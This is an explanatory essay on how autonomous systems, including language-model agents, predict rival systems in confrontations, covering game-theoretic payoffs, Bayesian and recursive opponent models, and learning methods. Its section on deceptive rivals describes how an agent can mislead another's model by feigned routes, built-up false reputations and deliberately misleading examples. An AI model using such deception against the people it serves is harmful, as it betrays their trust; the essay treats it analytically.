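# How two AI systems would read and predict each other in a confrontation

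## What does each machine have to guess about the other?

Opponent modelling is the practice of predicting a rival's behaviour from what one can observe of it. Poker players and generals do it, and so do some machines. Here, two autonomous systems from different makers meet in a confrontation. Autonomous systems choose their actions without a person approving each one, and a confrontation is an encounter in which their aims conflict at least in part and each one's result depends on what both do. The problem is hard because each system's best action depends on what the other will do, and often neither can wait to see the other's choice. Game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, supplies most of the vocabulary for describing this problem.

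In 2021 Fortem Technologies tested its DroneHunter, a drone that catches other drones, in the Utah desert. According to Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), ground radar picked up an airplane-shaped drone, software steered the DroneHunter after it without a human pilot, and within seconds the two aircraft faced each other head-on. Suppose the target also flies on its own software, which another company wrote, and its task is to get past the DroneHunter.

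The hunter's software must first estimate what the target senses, because a drone may swerve if it has detected the hunter but will otherwise fly straight on. The software must also estimate the goal that the target's makers wrote or trained into it. A drone will probably break off under threat if it was built to come home, but probably won't if it was built to be expendable. The software then has to predict whether the target will go left or right in the next second. Last, it must estimate what the target's software predicts about the hunter. If the target predicts that the hunter will cut left, it will go right, and the hunter should go right as well.

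That last estimate can have any number of layers, since the target's software may run the same calculation about the hunter. The first layer is what you will do, the second is what you think I will do, and the third is what you think I think you will do. The number of layers in a prediction is called its order of reasoning. An error in one estimate can also cause errors in the others. A hunter that wrongly assumes the target has detected it may mistake straight flight for determination, and so misjudge the target's goal.

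### Where the question comes from

*The Age of AI* (2021), by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, contains the best-known statement of the problem in strategic writing. It starts with the Cold War, when states avoided nuclear catastrophe through deterrence (threatening retaliation so that an attack would not be worthwhile) and disarmament. According to Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the book argues that both depend on working out what the other side is thinking. A threat deters only a party that weighs the consequences roughly as the threatener supposes, and a treaty holds only if each party can form some idea of whether the other will keep it. *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels's review of the book, adds that the superpowers talked constantly and could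 count each other's warheads and launchers.

Kissinger and colleagues write that strategists traditionally assumed a human adversary whose decisions fit "a recognizable framework". An AI flying an aircraft follows its own logic, which an opponent may be unable to understand, and it may not respond to the usual signals and feints. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they warn that even the powers using such a weapon may not know "exactly what it will do in a given situation". A government in that position can't reliably tell its rival what its own forces will do, even if it wants to.

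A state also may not want to disclose the weapons and tactics its AI has developed. *The Metamorphosis*, an earlier article in The Atlantic by the same three men, points out that a rival's ignorance of them is an advantage, which the state would give up by revealing them in negotiations.

Most of this concerns people trying to read a machine, but the book also claims that "AI will battle AI", according to another review, Diplomatic Courier's *Humanity in the Age of AI*. In a TIME interview, *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, Kissinger said that nobody could tell exactly what would happen "when AI fighter planes on both sides interact". At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he worried that different cultures would develop very different AI capacities, which would then meet with less human control. In an earlier scenario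 from NDU Press (2018), the United States and China each fielded an AI system that picked out the predictors of an adversary's actions, and China tested its system less rigorously.

There are two separate reasons for worry here: the machine's logic is foreign, and, as Kissinger said of the fighter planes, nobody had tried these weapons in a broad-scale operation. The second reason is stronger. A pilot's confusion about a machine's manoeuvres is poor evidence that another machine, trained on thousands of recordings of those manoeuvres, would fail to predict them. The book's argument does not settle whether machines can predict each other, which needs to be tested by experiment.

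Cronin, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War*, has the opposite worry, that governments will think AI has made their rivals readable. Planners in Beijing or Pyongyang who trust a model's forecast of American behaviour may discount what Washington says and does to warn them off. The two fears can both be justified, because planners can believe a forecast that is wrong.

### The terms

A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which a system turns what it observes into actions. An opponent model is whatever a system uses to predict another's actions, beliefs or aims, such as an elaborate simulation or a simple count of past moves. The best response to a prediction is the action with the best expected result if that prediction is right. An equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its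 own policy. Equilibrium policies may include random choices, and some games have no equilibrium without them.

Self-play means training or testing a system against copies of itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program. According to The Atlantic, it was given only the rules of chess, trained entirely through self-play, and became the best player in the world in less than 24 hours. Cross-play means testing a system with or against systems that somebody else trained separately. An encounter between machines from different makers is cross-play, even if nobody tested them together beforehand.

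### What a good prediction is worth

Three small games show how much the value of prediction varies. In each table cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In matching pennies, whatever one side wins, the other loses. A is the hunter and B is the target, and A wins if both go the same way.

| Matching pennies | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
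| A goes right | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If A predicts B's move correctly with probability *p*, A wins *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, per round on average, and B loses the same amount. Guessing at random wins nothing, being right 60% of the time wins 0.2, and perfect prediction wins 1. Suppose B goes left 70% of the time. An A that knows this always goes left and wins 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round. That 0.4 is B's exploitability, which is how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent that knows it fully. B can reduce it to zero by tossing a fair coin, because then no opponent model can be right more than half the time on average. But B then also wins nothing on average, even from a predictable A.

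The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with a common interest. For example, two rival systems might use the same radio band, and each can either leave the other's link alone (cooperate) or jam it (defect).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If this game is played once and both sides choose independently, A doesn't need to predict B's move. A gets more by defecting whether B cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

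Repetition changes this, because B's later moves can depend on A's earlier ones. Suppose B plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying A's previous move. Over ten rounds, an A that always defects gets 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. An A that always cooperates gets 30, and one that defects only in the last round gets 32. But if B always defects, an A that always cooperates gets 0 and one that always defects gets 10. Predicting B's policy, meaning how B would respond to each thing A might do, is therefore much more useful than predicting only B's next move.

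In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In a machine version, two vehicles approach a gap wide enough for only one, and each can hold its course or yield.

| Chicken | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A holds | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Here, if B is going to yield, A gains 1 by predicting this correctly, because it holds and gets 1 instead of 0. If B is going to hold, A gains 9 by predicting correctly, because it yields and loses 1 instead of 10. Let *q* be the probability that B holds. On average, A gets 1 − 11*q* by holding and −*q* by yielding, so holding is better only if *q* is below one tenth, which means A must be more than 90% sure that B will yield.

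Being good at prediction can also hurt a player in this game. If B knows that A always predicts its move correctly and plays the best response, B can gain by holding, because A will foresee this, yield and lose 1. A would be in a stronger position if it ignored B altogether and B knew this. In Cronin's scenario, the danger comes instead from a wrong prediction. A sincerely warns that it will hold, but B's model forecasts that A will yield. B trusts the model and holds, and both lose 10.

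### Two ways to fail

In Cronin's case, one or both sides mispredict the other's behaviour. For example, A may have built its model from recordings in which B's make of vehicle always gave way, but the maker has since changed the software. Better data, or a more accurate statement of uncertainty, would have helped.

The other failure can happen without any such error. Chicken has two equilibria in which one machine holds and the other yields, and nothing in the payoffs favours either of them. It has a third in which each machine holds at random one time in ten. If both machines follow this third policy and each knows the other does, both opponent models are right. The machines will still both hold, and so crash, in one encounter out of a hundred, and each will lose 0.1 per encounter on average. If both instead followed the rule that the machine coming from the west yields, they would never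 crash, and each would average zero if it came from each side equally often.

Studying the rival more would not remove that loss. The machines face a coordination problem, in which several joint outcomes would work but the parties must choose the same one. It helps to have a convention (a shared habit that lets each know which outcome to expect), a signal (an action or message meant to change what the other expects) or a commitment (a restriction on one's own future choices that the other can see and believe).

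Matching pennies has no joint outcome for the machines to settle on, so only misprediction can do harm. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, both machines may predict each other perfectly and immediately settle on a result that is bad for both. In chicken, either misprediction or failure to settle on an outcome can lead to a crash, and an investigator can't tell from the crash alone which one occurred. This matters when considering cases such as the low-speed collision between two universities' robot cars in 2007.

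### What is different about machines

People face all of these games too, but the most obvious difference is speed. A person who misreads a rival often has time to notice, or to telephone. Two machines can make an error, react to it and react to the reaction before anyone looks, and if they carry weapons, the exchange may escalate when neither government wanted it to. Slowing down only one side is unattractive because, as Kissinger told TIME, an attacker that moves faster than a human can analyse gives the defender an incentive to automate, though not so far that the system acts on a judgement its owner would not have made. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) presents the same speed as an asset and predicts that governments with powerful AI will be able to make decisions in real time. Speed can also help machines predict each other if they meet repeatedly. Trading programs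 that meet thousands of times an hour can gather evidence about each other quickly, which interceptors that meet once have no chance to do.

A maker can put the same policy into a thousand machines, so a rival that watches a few of them learns something about the rest. A rival that captures one, or steals the software, can rehearse against it in simulation as often as it likes, which isn't possible with a human general. But the maker can also change all thousand machines overnight with an update, and the rival's opponent model may then be useless.

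Software is also open to inspection, at least in principle. Anyone who obtains a short hand-written program can read its rule. A learned policy is a large collection of numbers, and someone who obtains them can run the policy without learning why it acts as it does. Schmidt, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared such systems to a teenager who can't explain what he did. Owners also have reasons to keep the code secret. Kissinger noted at the same event that a state which warns an adversary about a danger may teach the adversary a technique it had not yet developed.

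A machine may never have encountered its rival in training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has urged militaries to avoid "unanticipated interaction" between AI systems, according to ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI*. Secrecy makes such interaction more likely, and Kissinger and colleagues write that a competitor may train its AI "in silence and secrecy".

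Self-play does not close this gap, as the game of chicken shows. One company's vehicles, training only against each other, might settle on the rule that the vehicle from the west yields, while another company's settle on the rule that the vehicle from the east yields. Each fleet performs faultlessly in its own tests and averages zero. When the two fleets meet, both vehicles yield if the first company's comes from the west, but if it comes from the east, both hold and each loses 10. If the two cases are equally common, each side averages −5, far worse than the −0.1 it would average if both machines held at random one time in ten. Self-play would do no such damage in matching pennies, because the equilibrium there is to flip a fair coin, which is safe against any opponent.

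## How does a program build a model of its opponent?

When a vehicle meets one from an unfamiliar fleet, it can predict the other's behaviour only from what the other does and what its own makers supplied in advance. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods for such cases. Different methods predict the rival's next action, its goal, or the general class of its behaviour, such as "defensive" or "aggressive".

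The simplest model is a count of the opponent's past actions. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing actions in the same proportions as before, and plays the best response to those proportions. A single overall count works badly when the opponent's choice depends on the situation. A rock-paper-scissors player may switch moves after a loss, and a program can detect this only if it keeps separate counts for separate histories. One round has nine possible outcomes, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible histories of the last three rounds, and in a match of 500 rounds each would come up less than once on average.

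### Choosing from a list of types

A program can learn faster if it starts with a list of possible opponents. Each entry, called a type, is a rule that takes any history of play and gives a probability for every action. An expert may write the types by hand, or the program may have learned them from earlier opponents. The program starts with a prior probability for each type. After each observed action, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

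Suppose a program models its rival as either aggressive, attacking in 80% of rounds, or cautious, attacking in 20%, and initially assigns each type a 50% probability.

| Attacks seen in a row | Probability that the rival is aggressive | Predicted chance of an attack next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

After two attacks, the aggressive type has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the cautious type has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability that the opponent is aggressive is 0.32 / 0.34, or 94%. The predicted probability of an attack in the third round is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76.

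Now suppose the rival is neither type and attacks at random in 60% of rounds. Each attack multiplies the odds in favour of the aggressive type by four, and each pause divides them by four. After 100 rounds with 60 attacks and 40 pauses, the odds are 4 to the power of 20, or about a trillion to one. The program therefore forecasts an attack with 80% probability when the true figure is 60%, and more data will raise the odds further without correcting the forecast.

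The program's predictions are even worse against a rival that strictly alternates between attacking and pausing. After every attack, the program gives another attack a 68% chance, but the rival pauses. After every pause, the program considers its two types equally likely again and forecasts a 50% chance of attack, although an attack is certain. A person would probably notice the pattern within a few rounds, but the program never will, because neither type on its list alternates.

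Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other, so, as Albrecht and Stone point out, one type can end up with all the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong. A theorem by Kalai and Lehrer guarantees that predictions will come arbitrarily close to the rival's true behaviour if the program gives a nonzero probability to every event that really has one. The example breaks this condition because the rival will attack in 60% of rounds in the long run, and that outcome has zero probability under both types on the list.

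Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, add a check on the types, the hypothesised behaviours a program uses to predict its rival. During play, their program tests whether the rival's actions look like something the type would produce. In a simple test of this kind, a type that attacks in 80% of rounds should produce about 80 attacks in 100, with a standard deviation of 4. Sixty attacks is five standard deviations too few, so the program can reject the type and switch to another way of learning or a cautious default policy. They also found that the choice of prior can significantly affect long-term payoffs, so a designer can't assume that experience will correct a careless choice.

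The list does not have to include the rival's exact behaviour. Albrecht and Stone describe a pursuit game on a grid in which a program did well against behaviours that were not on its list, as long as the list included something similar.

A program can infer goals in much the same way. It assigns a prior probability to each of a drone's possible destinations, then compares the observed flight path with the most efficient route to each one. If the path so far would be a ten-kilometre detour on the way to a power station but lies on the direct route to an airfield, the airfield becomes more probable. This assumes that the drone tends to take efficient routes.

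### Reasoning about the rival's reasoning

It is hard to list a rival's possible strategies in advance if the rival is also predicting the program, because its behaviour then depends on what it expects the program to do. Recursive methods simulate the rival's reasoning instead. In the simplest version, level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a fixed habit, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

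In one game, five players each name a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their numbers average about 50, so a level-1 player says 40 (ignoring the small effect of its own number on the average). A level-2 player expects the others to say 40 and says 32. A level-3 player says 26, and with unlimited depth the numbers fall to 1. But if most of the others are at level 1, a level-5 player, who says 16, loses to a level-2 player. Reasoning too deeply can hurt a player as much as reasoning too little, so a program also has to estimate its rival's depth, as Yoshida, Dolan and Friston pointed out in *Game Theory of Mind* (2008).

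People don't seem to reason many levels deep. Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues found an average depth of 1.5 when they fitted a related model to a large collection of human games. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, cite supporting evidence from economics, psychology and linguistics.

Bayesian k-ToM adds learning to these levels. ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. *Reading wild minds*, a study in which primates of seven species played hide-and-seek for fruit, describes the two lowest levels. A 0-ToM hider tracks how often the seeker has recently chosen each hand, and hides the fruit in the hand it predicts the seeker won't choose. A 1-ToM hider assumes that the seeker is a 0-ToM player tracking the hider's choices. If the fruit has mostly been in the left hand lately, such a seeker would choose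 left, so the hider uses the right. *The Social Bayesian Brain* used k-ToM programs to play against people and to analyse their choices. Researchers have since had language models play against these programs.

The most general recursive method is the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which a program can't observe the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. In the interactive version, each state also includes a possible model of the rival. For the DroneHunter, one state might be that the target is 200 metres ahead, has not detected the hunter and is heading home. The target's model may in turn contain probabilities for different models of the hunter. Because this nesting can go on forever, only approximate solutions are computable in general, according to *A Framework for Sequential Planning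 in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011).

In practice, designers stop the nesting at a fixed depth. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines this finite version in levels. At level 0, a state is just a physical situation, and each higher level adds a model of the rival from the level below. The program solves the lowest level first, treating the other side as random noise, then uses each level's answers to solve the next.

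Each added layer of reasoning multiplies the work. Suppose A considers five models of B, each of these contains five models of A, and each of those contains five models of B. A then has to solve 125 problems at the bottom layer, and a fourth layer would make it 625. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for actions, which is the product of the players' numbers of options, raised to the power of the depth. For two players with ten options each, the formula gives 100 at depth 1 and a million at depth 3.

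Uncertainty about the rival accounts for much of this growth. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces that uncertainty by assuming a fully observable environment and one model of each player per level. To solve its own level 3, the program must solve levels 0 to 2 for the rival, which in turn requires solving levels 0 and 1 for itself. If it stores its answers, it solves only six problems in all.

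Deeper recursion also seems to stop helping quickly. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments in which de Weerd and colleagues had recursive programs play each other at repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, and found no significant benefit beyond level 2. Each program in such a match also assumes that it reasons more deeply than the other, so at least one of them must be wrong.

Shen and colleagues avoid deep recursion by returning to fictitious play. A language model writes a strategy for each party, then repeatedly rewrites each strategy as a best response to a summary of the other parties' earlier ones. In their words, this replaces reasoning "K levels deep" with reasoning "one level deep, K times". Across 13 games and negotiations, these strategies earned more on average than those of competing methods and did better against adversaries that adapted to them. But the same language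 model writes every party's strategy before the encounter begins, so the preparation helps only if the real rival behaves somewhat like the imagined one.

### Learning a model from past behaviour

Designers can also train a neural network to predict from examples, without giving it the list of types or the levels. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the movements of many simple artificial agents in grid worlds. The network produced a short numerical summary of an agent's character from its past episodes, then used that summary to predict the agent's behaviour in a new episode. Because it had trained on a whole population, it could begin to predict a new agent after a few observations. Such a network still depends on the new agent resembling the ones in its training data.

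Language models have learned from a huge amount of text about how people play games and negotiate, so one can ask them what an opponent will do. But their answers can be very unstable. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small version of poker, the probability a language model gave to an opponent's move could range from 10% to 90% in the same context.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *SOM*, short for Structured Opponent Modeling, by making the language model write out an explicit model of its opponent. SOM keeps a diagram that starts with an arrow from each of the agent's observations straight to the opponent's action. After each round, the language model writes an explanation of why the opponent acted as it did, and a second step turns the explanation into a chain from observation to action. In the number-guessing game described above, one chain ran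 from the last round's average, through the opponent's estimate of the current average, to the opponent's choice. SOM counts how often each intermediate idea, such as that estimate, comes up and keeps the two most frequent.

The language model predicts the next move by following the arrows one step at a time. At each step, it receives examples of reasoning that previously led to correct predictions about the same opponent.

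In the guessing game, SOM won 53% of rounds on average across different kinds of opponents, compared with 45% for an agent using level-k reasoning and 8% for the plain language model. Ties count as wins, and Cao and colleagues expected a player facing equally skilled opponents to win 20% to 30% of rounds. They also ran an auction game in which players bid for water to stay alive for up to ten rounds. SOM survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the level-k agent and 5.1 for the plain model.

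Cao and colleagues also added SOM's parts one at a time, against opponents prompted to reason step by step:

| Version | Average error in predicting opponents' numbers | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate ideas | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare ideas removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With past examples (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

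The intermediate ideas made the biggest difference to winning, although they reduced the average error by only about three percentage points. Average error is evidently a poor guide to how useful a prediction is in this game, perhaps because only the closest number wins.

An opponent model built by one AI system can also work in another. Cao and colleagues took one built by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI system, and copied it to the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B. The smaller system's win rate against the same opponents rose from 7% to 31% without further training. A developer could therefore use one strong system to study a rival, then copy the opponent model to many cheaper systems.

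However, SOM used about 97,000 tokens (fragments of words) per guessing game while building its diagram, around 22 times as many as the plain model, and about 36,000 once the diagram was finished. The guessing game had only 50 rounds for each type of opponent, and every player in the main comparison was GPT-4o under a different prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well SOM would read a rival built on another maker's model. Cao and colleagues also caution that the arrows represent dependencies inferred from behaviour, which may not be the opponent's real reasons.

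Unlike SOM, which leaves the language model unchanged, *EpiAgent* (2026) trained a small language model to guess its opponent's hidden persona before choosing an action. The model played against itself in bargaining and simplified poker, and the training rewarded guesses that made the opponent's later behaviour easier to predict. To measure how much the guesses helped, the researchers replaced them with random personas or with the true one. In one poker role, the model's average reward was 0.049 with random personas, 0.181 with its own guesses and 0.232 with the true persona, so the guesses gave about 72% of the improvement that the true persona gave over random ones. Across both games and both roles, this share ranged from 23% to 80%.

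The choice was still from a short list of three possible personas in bargaining and four in poker. The training also used the model's own predictions of how an opponent with a given persona would respond. That is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is the same model, but a rival from another developer may express the same persona quite differently.

### Playing an equilibrium instead

A program can also do without a model of its opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take equal turns in any position that gives an advantage. Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on this when it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It played close to an equilibrium that it had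 computed in advance, and did not look for weaknesses in individual players. Overnight it repaired gaps in its own strategy that the professionals' bets had exposed. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player tables, where an equilibrium policy may lose on average.

Equilibrium play can leave a weak opponent's mistakes unpunished. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which scores zero on average against anyone. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. But an opponent that discovers this can play scissors and win every round, so the exploitability of always playing paper is 1.

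A program can mix the two policies. If it plays paper in a fraction *w* of rounds and follows the equilibrium in the rest, it earns 0.25*w* against the rock-heavy rival, and its exploitability is *w*. If *w* is 0.2, it earns 0.05 and risks losing 0.2. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has this habit, and suppose that otherwise it is a fully informed opponent playing scissors. The program's expected winnings are 0.25*wp* − *w*(1 − *p*), or *w*(1.25*p* − 1). This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8, so the program should leave the equilibrium only if it is more than 80% sure of its model.

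Chen and colleagues built this compromise into SAGE. Its language model starts from an equilibrium policy, receives probabilities for several styles of opponent, and chooses how far to depart from the equilibrium. The probabilities combine the whole history of play with a separate estimate from recent games, which helps when an opponent changes style. In Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with a six-card deck, SAGE won an average of 1.14 per game against six standard styles of play, compared with 0.91 for a near-equilibrium program that did not adapt.

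SAGE did less well against some of the more capable agents. In Leduc hold'em it beat the near-equilibrium program by 0.50 per game, but it lost 2.97 per game to a language model that had the equilibrium policy and no opponent estimates. It also lost slightly to the near-equilibrium program in two other games. These matches lasted only 60 games each, so luck may explain some of the differences. Still, the results fit the idea that adapting helps most against opponents with strong habits.

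Equilibrium play is not safe in chicken, where two vehicles can each follow an equilibrium policy and still crash.

### Changing what the rival learns

If a rival is also learning, a program can influence what the rival will do later. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2018) introduced a learning rule, LOLA, based on this idea. Let *a* and *b* be the adjustable numbers in the policies of a program A and its rival B, and let V(*a*, *b*) be A's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes *a* in the direction that increases V(*a*, *b*), as if *b* were fixed. LOLA changes *a* to increase V(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), where Δ*b* is the change B is about to make to increase its own payoff. Since Δ*b* depends partly on *a*, A can gain by steering what B learns.

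Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, A cooperates with probability *p* if B has just cooperated and with probability *q* if B has just defected. By cooperating, B gives up at most 2 in the current round, since it gets 3 instead of 5. This raises A's probability of cooperating in the next round by *p* − *q*, and A's cooperation is worth at least 3 to B. If *p* − *q* is more than two thirds, B does better to cooperate in every round except the last, and a B that learns from its payoffs will tend to do so.

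An ordinary learner in A's place can miss this opportunity. If B does not yet respond to A's moves, defecting gives A a higher score in every round, so both *p* and *q* fall, and B then learns to defect too. LOLA also accounts for how a high *p* and a low *q* would change B's next learning step. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA learners learned to play roughly tit for tat, while two ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting.

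LOLA looks only a short way ahead and needs either access to the rival's policy or an estimate of it. Cao and colleagues mention a later method, M-FOS (2022), which shapes a rival over a longer period by trial and error. Neither method is much use when two interceptors meet only once, because the rival has no time to learn.

### How a deceptive rival can exploit the model

Most methods for recognising a rival's plan assume that the rival doesn't know it is being observed, according to Albrecht and Stone. In a confrontation, that assumption is usually false. A drone that expects the program hunting it to infer its goal from its route can fly toward an airfield first and turn late toward its real target, a power station. The detour uses extra fuel, but it can mislead any program that assumes the drone will take an efficient path.

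Inference over types usually assumes that the rival's type stays the same. In the earlier example, an attacker can pause for five rounds, after which the program calculates odds of 1,024 to one that it is cautious. The attacker can then attack five times in a row, and before each attack the program will estimate the chance of an attack at less than one third. Giving more weight to recent rounds would correct the program's estimate sooner, but would also let the attacker build a false reputation in fewer rounds.

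Recursive methods assume that the rival reasons less deeply than the program and chooses its best action at that depth. A seeker that knows it faces a 1-ToM hider can work out which hand a simple counter would choose and pick the other. It will keep finding the fruit until the hider changes its estimate of how the seeker plays.

Learned models rely on past behaviour being a fair sample of future behaviour. SOM stores reasoning only from predictions that turned out to be correct, so a rival could mislead it by following an obvious habit while little is at stake and abandoning it when the stakes rise. Cao and colleagues tested SOM in a word game where one player hides its role, and it won more often than the other methods. But a hidden role is easier to cope with than an opponent that deliberately feeds SOM misleading examples.

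A program that leaves the equilibrium to exploit a weakness relies on that weakness being real. In rock-paper-scissors, the rival can fake a preference for rock without losing anything on average while the program still plays each move a third of the time. Once the program switches to always playing paper, the rival loses an average of 0.25 points per round by keeping up the pretence, but can recover four rounds of those losses by playing scissors once.

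LOLA assumes that its rival will keep adjusting its policy toward higher payoffs. In the game of chicken, LOLA can't change the behavior of a rival that always holds its course, so it does best to yield. A rival that can learn therefore has a reason to hide that ability.

A program that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't rely on a model of its rival's habits, so the rival has no model to deceive. But the program's makers must give it the right payoffs. If they counted every downed drone as a win and left out the cost of the interceptor, a rival could send cheap decoys until the defender had no interceptors left.

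## Can two machines that model each other both be right?

In matching pennies, a hunting drone and its target cannot both predict each other's next move correctly, however good their software is, if both programs are deterministic and play the best response to their predictions. A deterministic program always makes the same move in the same situation. As before, A (the hunter) wins if both go the same way, and B (the target) wins if they go different ways.

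1. Suppose A is going to go left.
2. B predicts this correctly, so B goes right.
3. A predicts correctly that B will go right, so A goes right.
4. This contradicts line 1, so A can't be going left.
5. Swapping left and right in lines 1 to 4 shows that A can't be going right either.

Exactly one program predicts wrongly in each round. A goes where it expects B to go, while B expects A to go one way and goes the other, so each program wins only when its prediction is correct. Since each round has one winner, the two accuracy rates add up to 100% over a long match, and if A improves to 60%, B drops to 40%.

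Tossing a coin removes the contradiction. If each machine goes left with probability one half, A can correctly predict that B has a 50% chance of going left, and B can correctly predict the same about A. A then wins half the time whatever it does, so tossing a coin is as good as any other choice. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) points out that each player can then predict the other's strategy but not its action. A machine's chance of guessing ten of the other's moves in a row is 1 in 1,024. The hunter's own operators can't predict its moves any better, which matters if they have to keep other aircraft out of its way.

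The coin must also be unpredictable to the rival. Computers often produce "random" numbers by running a fixed calculation on a starting number. A rival with the program and the starting number could predict every toss, and the contradiction would return.

In other games, both machines can be right without tossing a coin, for example when both defect in the single-round prisoner's dilemma or when one holds and the other yields in chicken. If each machine correctly predicts the other's policy and plays a best response to it, their policies form a Nash equilibrium by definition. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both machines to toss coins, so two best-responding machines can be right about each other only if they do that. It is much less clear how two machines that start with different expectations would reach an equilibrium.

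### When each program simulates the other

If A has a copy of B's program, it could run the copy to find out what B will do. But if B's program does the same with A's, the copy of B starts a copy of A, which starts another copy of B, and so on without any copy ever producing an answer.

A faster computer doesn't help, because it shortens each step without changing the number of steps. Suppose A's program takes *a* steps to finish and B's takes *b*. A has to run all of B's program and then take at least one more step to choose its move, so *a* is at least *b* + 1. For the same reason, *b* is at least *a* + 1. Then *a* is at least *a* + 2, which is impossible for any finite number.

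The recursive methods in the previous section avoid the problem by stopping at a fixed depth. In the number-guessing game the answers settle as the depth increases, but in matching pennies they never do. If a level-0 B goes left, a level-1 A goes left to match it, a level-2 B goes right to avoid matching, a level-3 A goes right, and a level-4 B goes left again. Two extra layers of reasoning always reverse a machine's move. A machine with much more computing power can beat a rival that stops at level 2 by simulating it, but then the rival's model of the stronger machine is wrong.

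*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) describes a similar limit on learning from experience. For any rule that forecasts the rival's next move from the history of play, there is a possible rival that goes left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of 50% or less, and goes right otherwise. The forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round, however much data the rule has, so no forecasting rule can work against every possible rival. Nachbar notes that the economist Ken Binmore had already compared such difficulties to the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No program can solve it.

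### The grain of truth

A machine doesn't need to predict every possible rival, only the one it meets. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which it will learn to do so. Their theorem is about a game that repeats forever, with any number of players. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions and starts with a prior over the others' policies, which it updates by Bayes' rule. It then plays a policy that maximises its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. If each prior gives some positive probability to the policies that the others are really using, the players' forecasts almost surely become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The positive probability is called a grain of truth, and it can be as small as you like. (The previous section gave a slightly weaker condition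 that is also enough.)

Suppose A gives a probability of one in a million to B always going left, and otherwise assumes that B tosses a coin. If B does always go left, each round doubles the odds in favour of the correct policy. The odds are about even after 20 rounds and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. If A had started with a probability of one in a trillion, it would have needed about 20 more rounds. The theorem sets no upper limit on how long learning can take.

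The forecasts also become accurate only for situations that arise, so a vehicle that always yields may never learn how its rival would react if it didn't.

In the example, A's prior contains a grain of truth, but B isn't maximising its payoff. Once A has learned B's habit, B loses every round, and B would change its policy if it understood this. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires that A considered B's policy possible and that the policy is best for B given B's beliefs. The grain of truth problem is that it is hard to find a large set of policies that meets both requirements.

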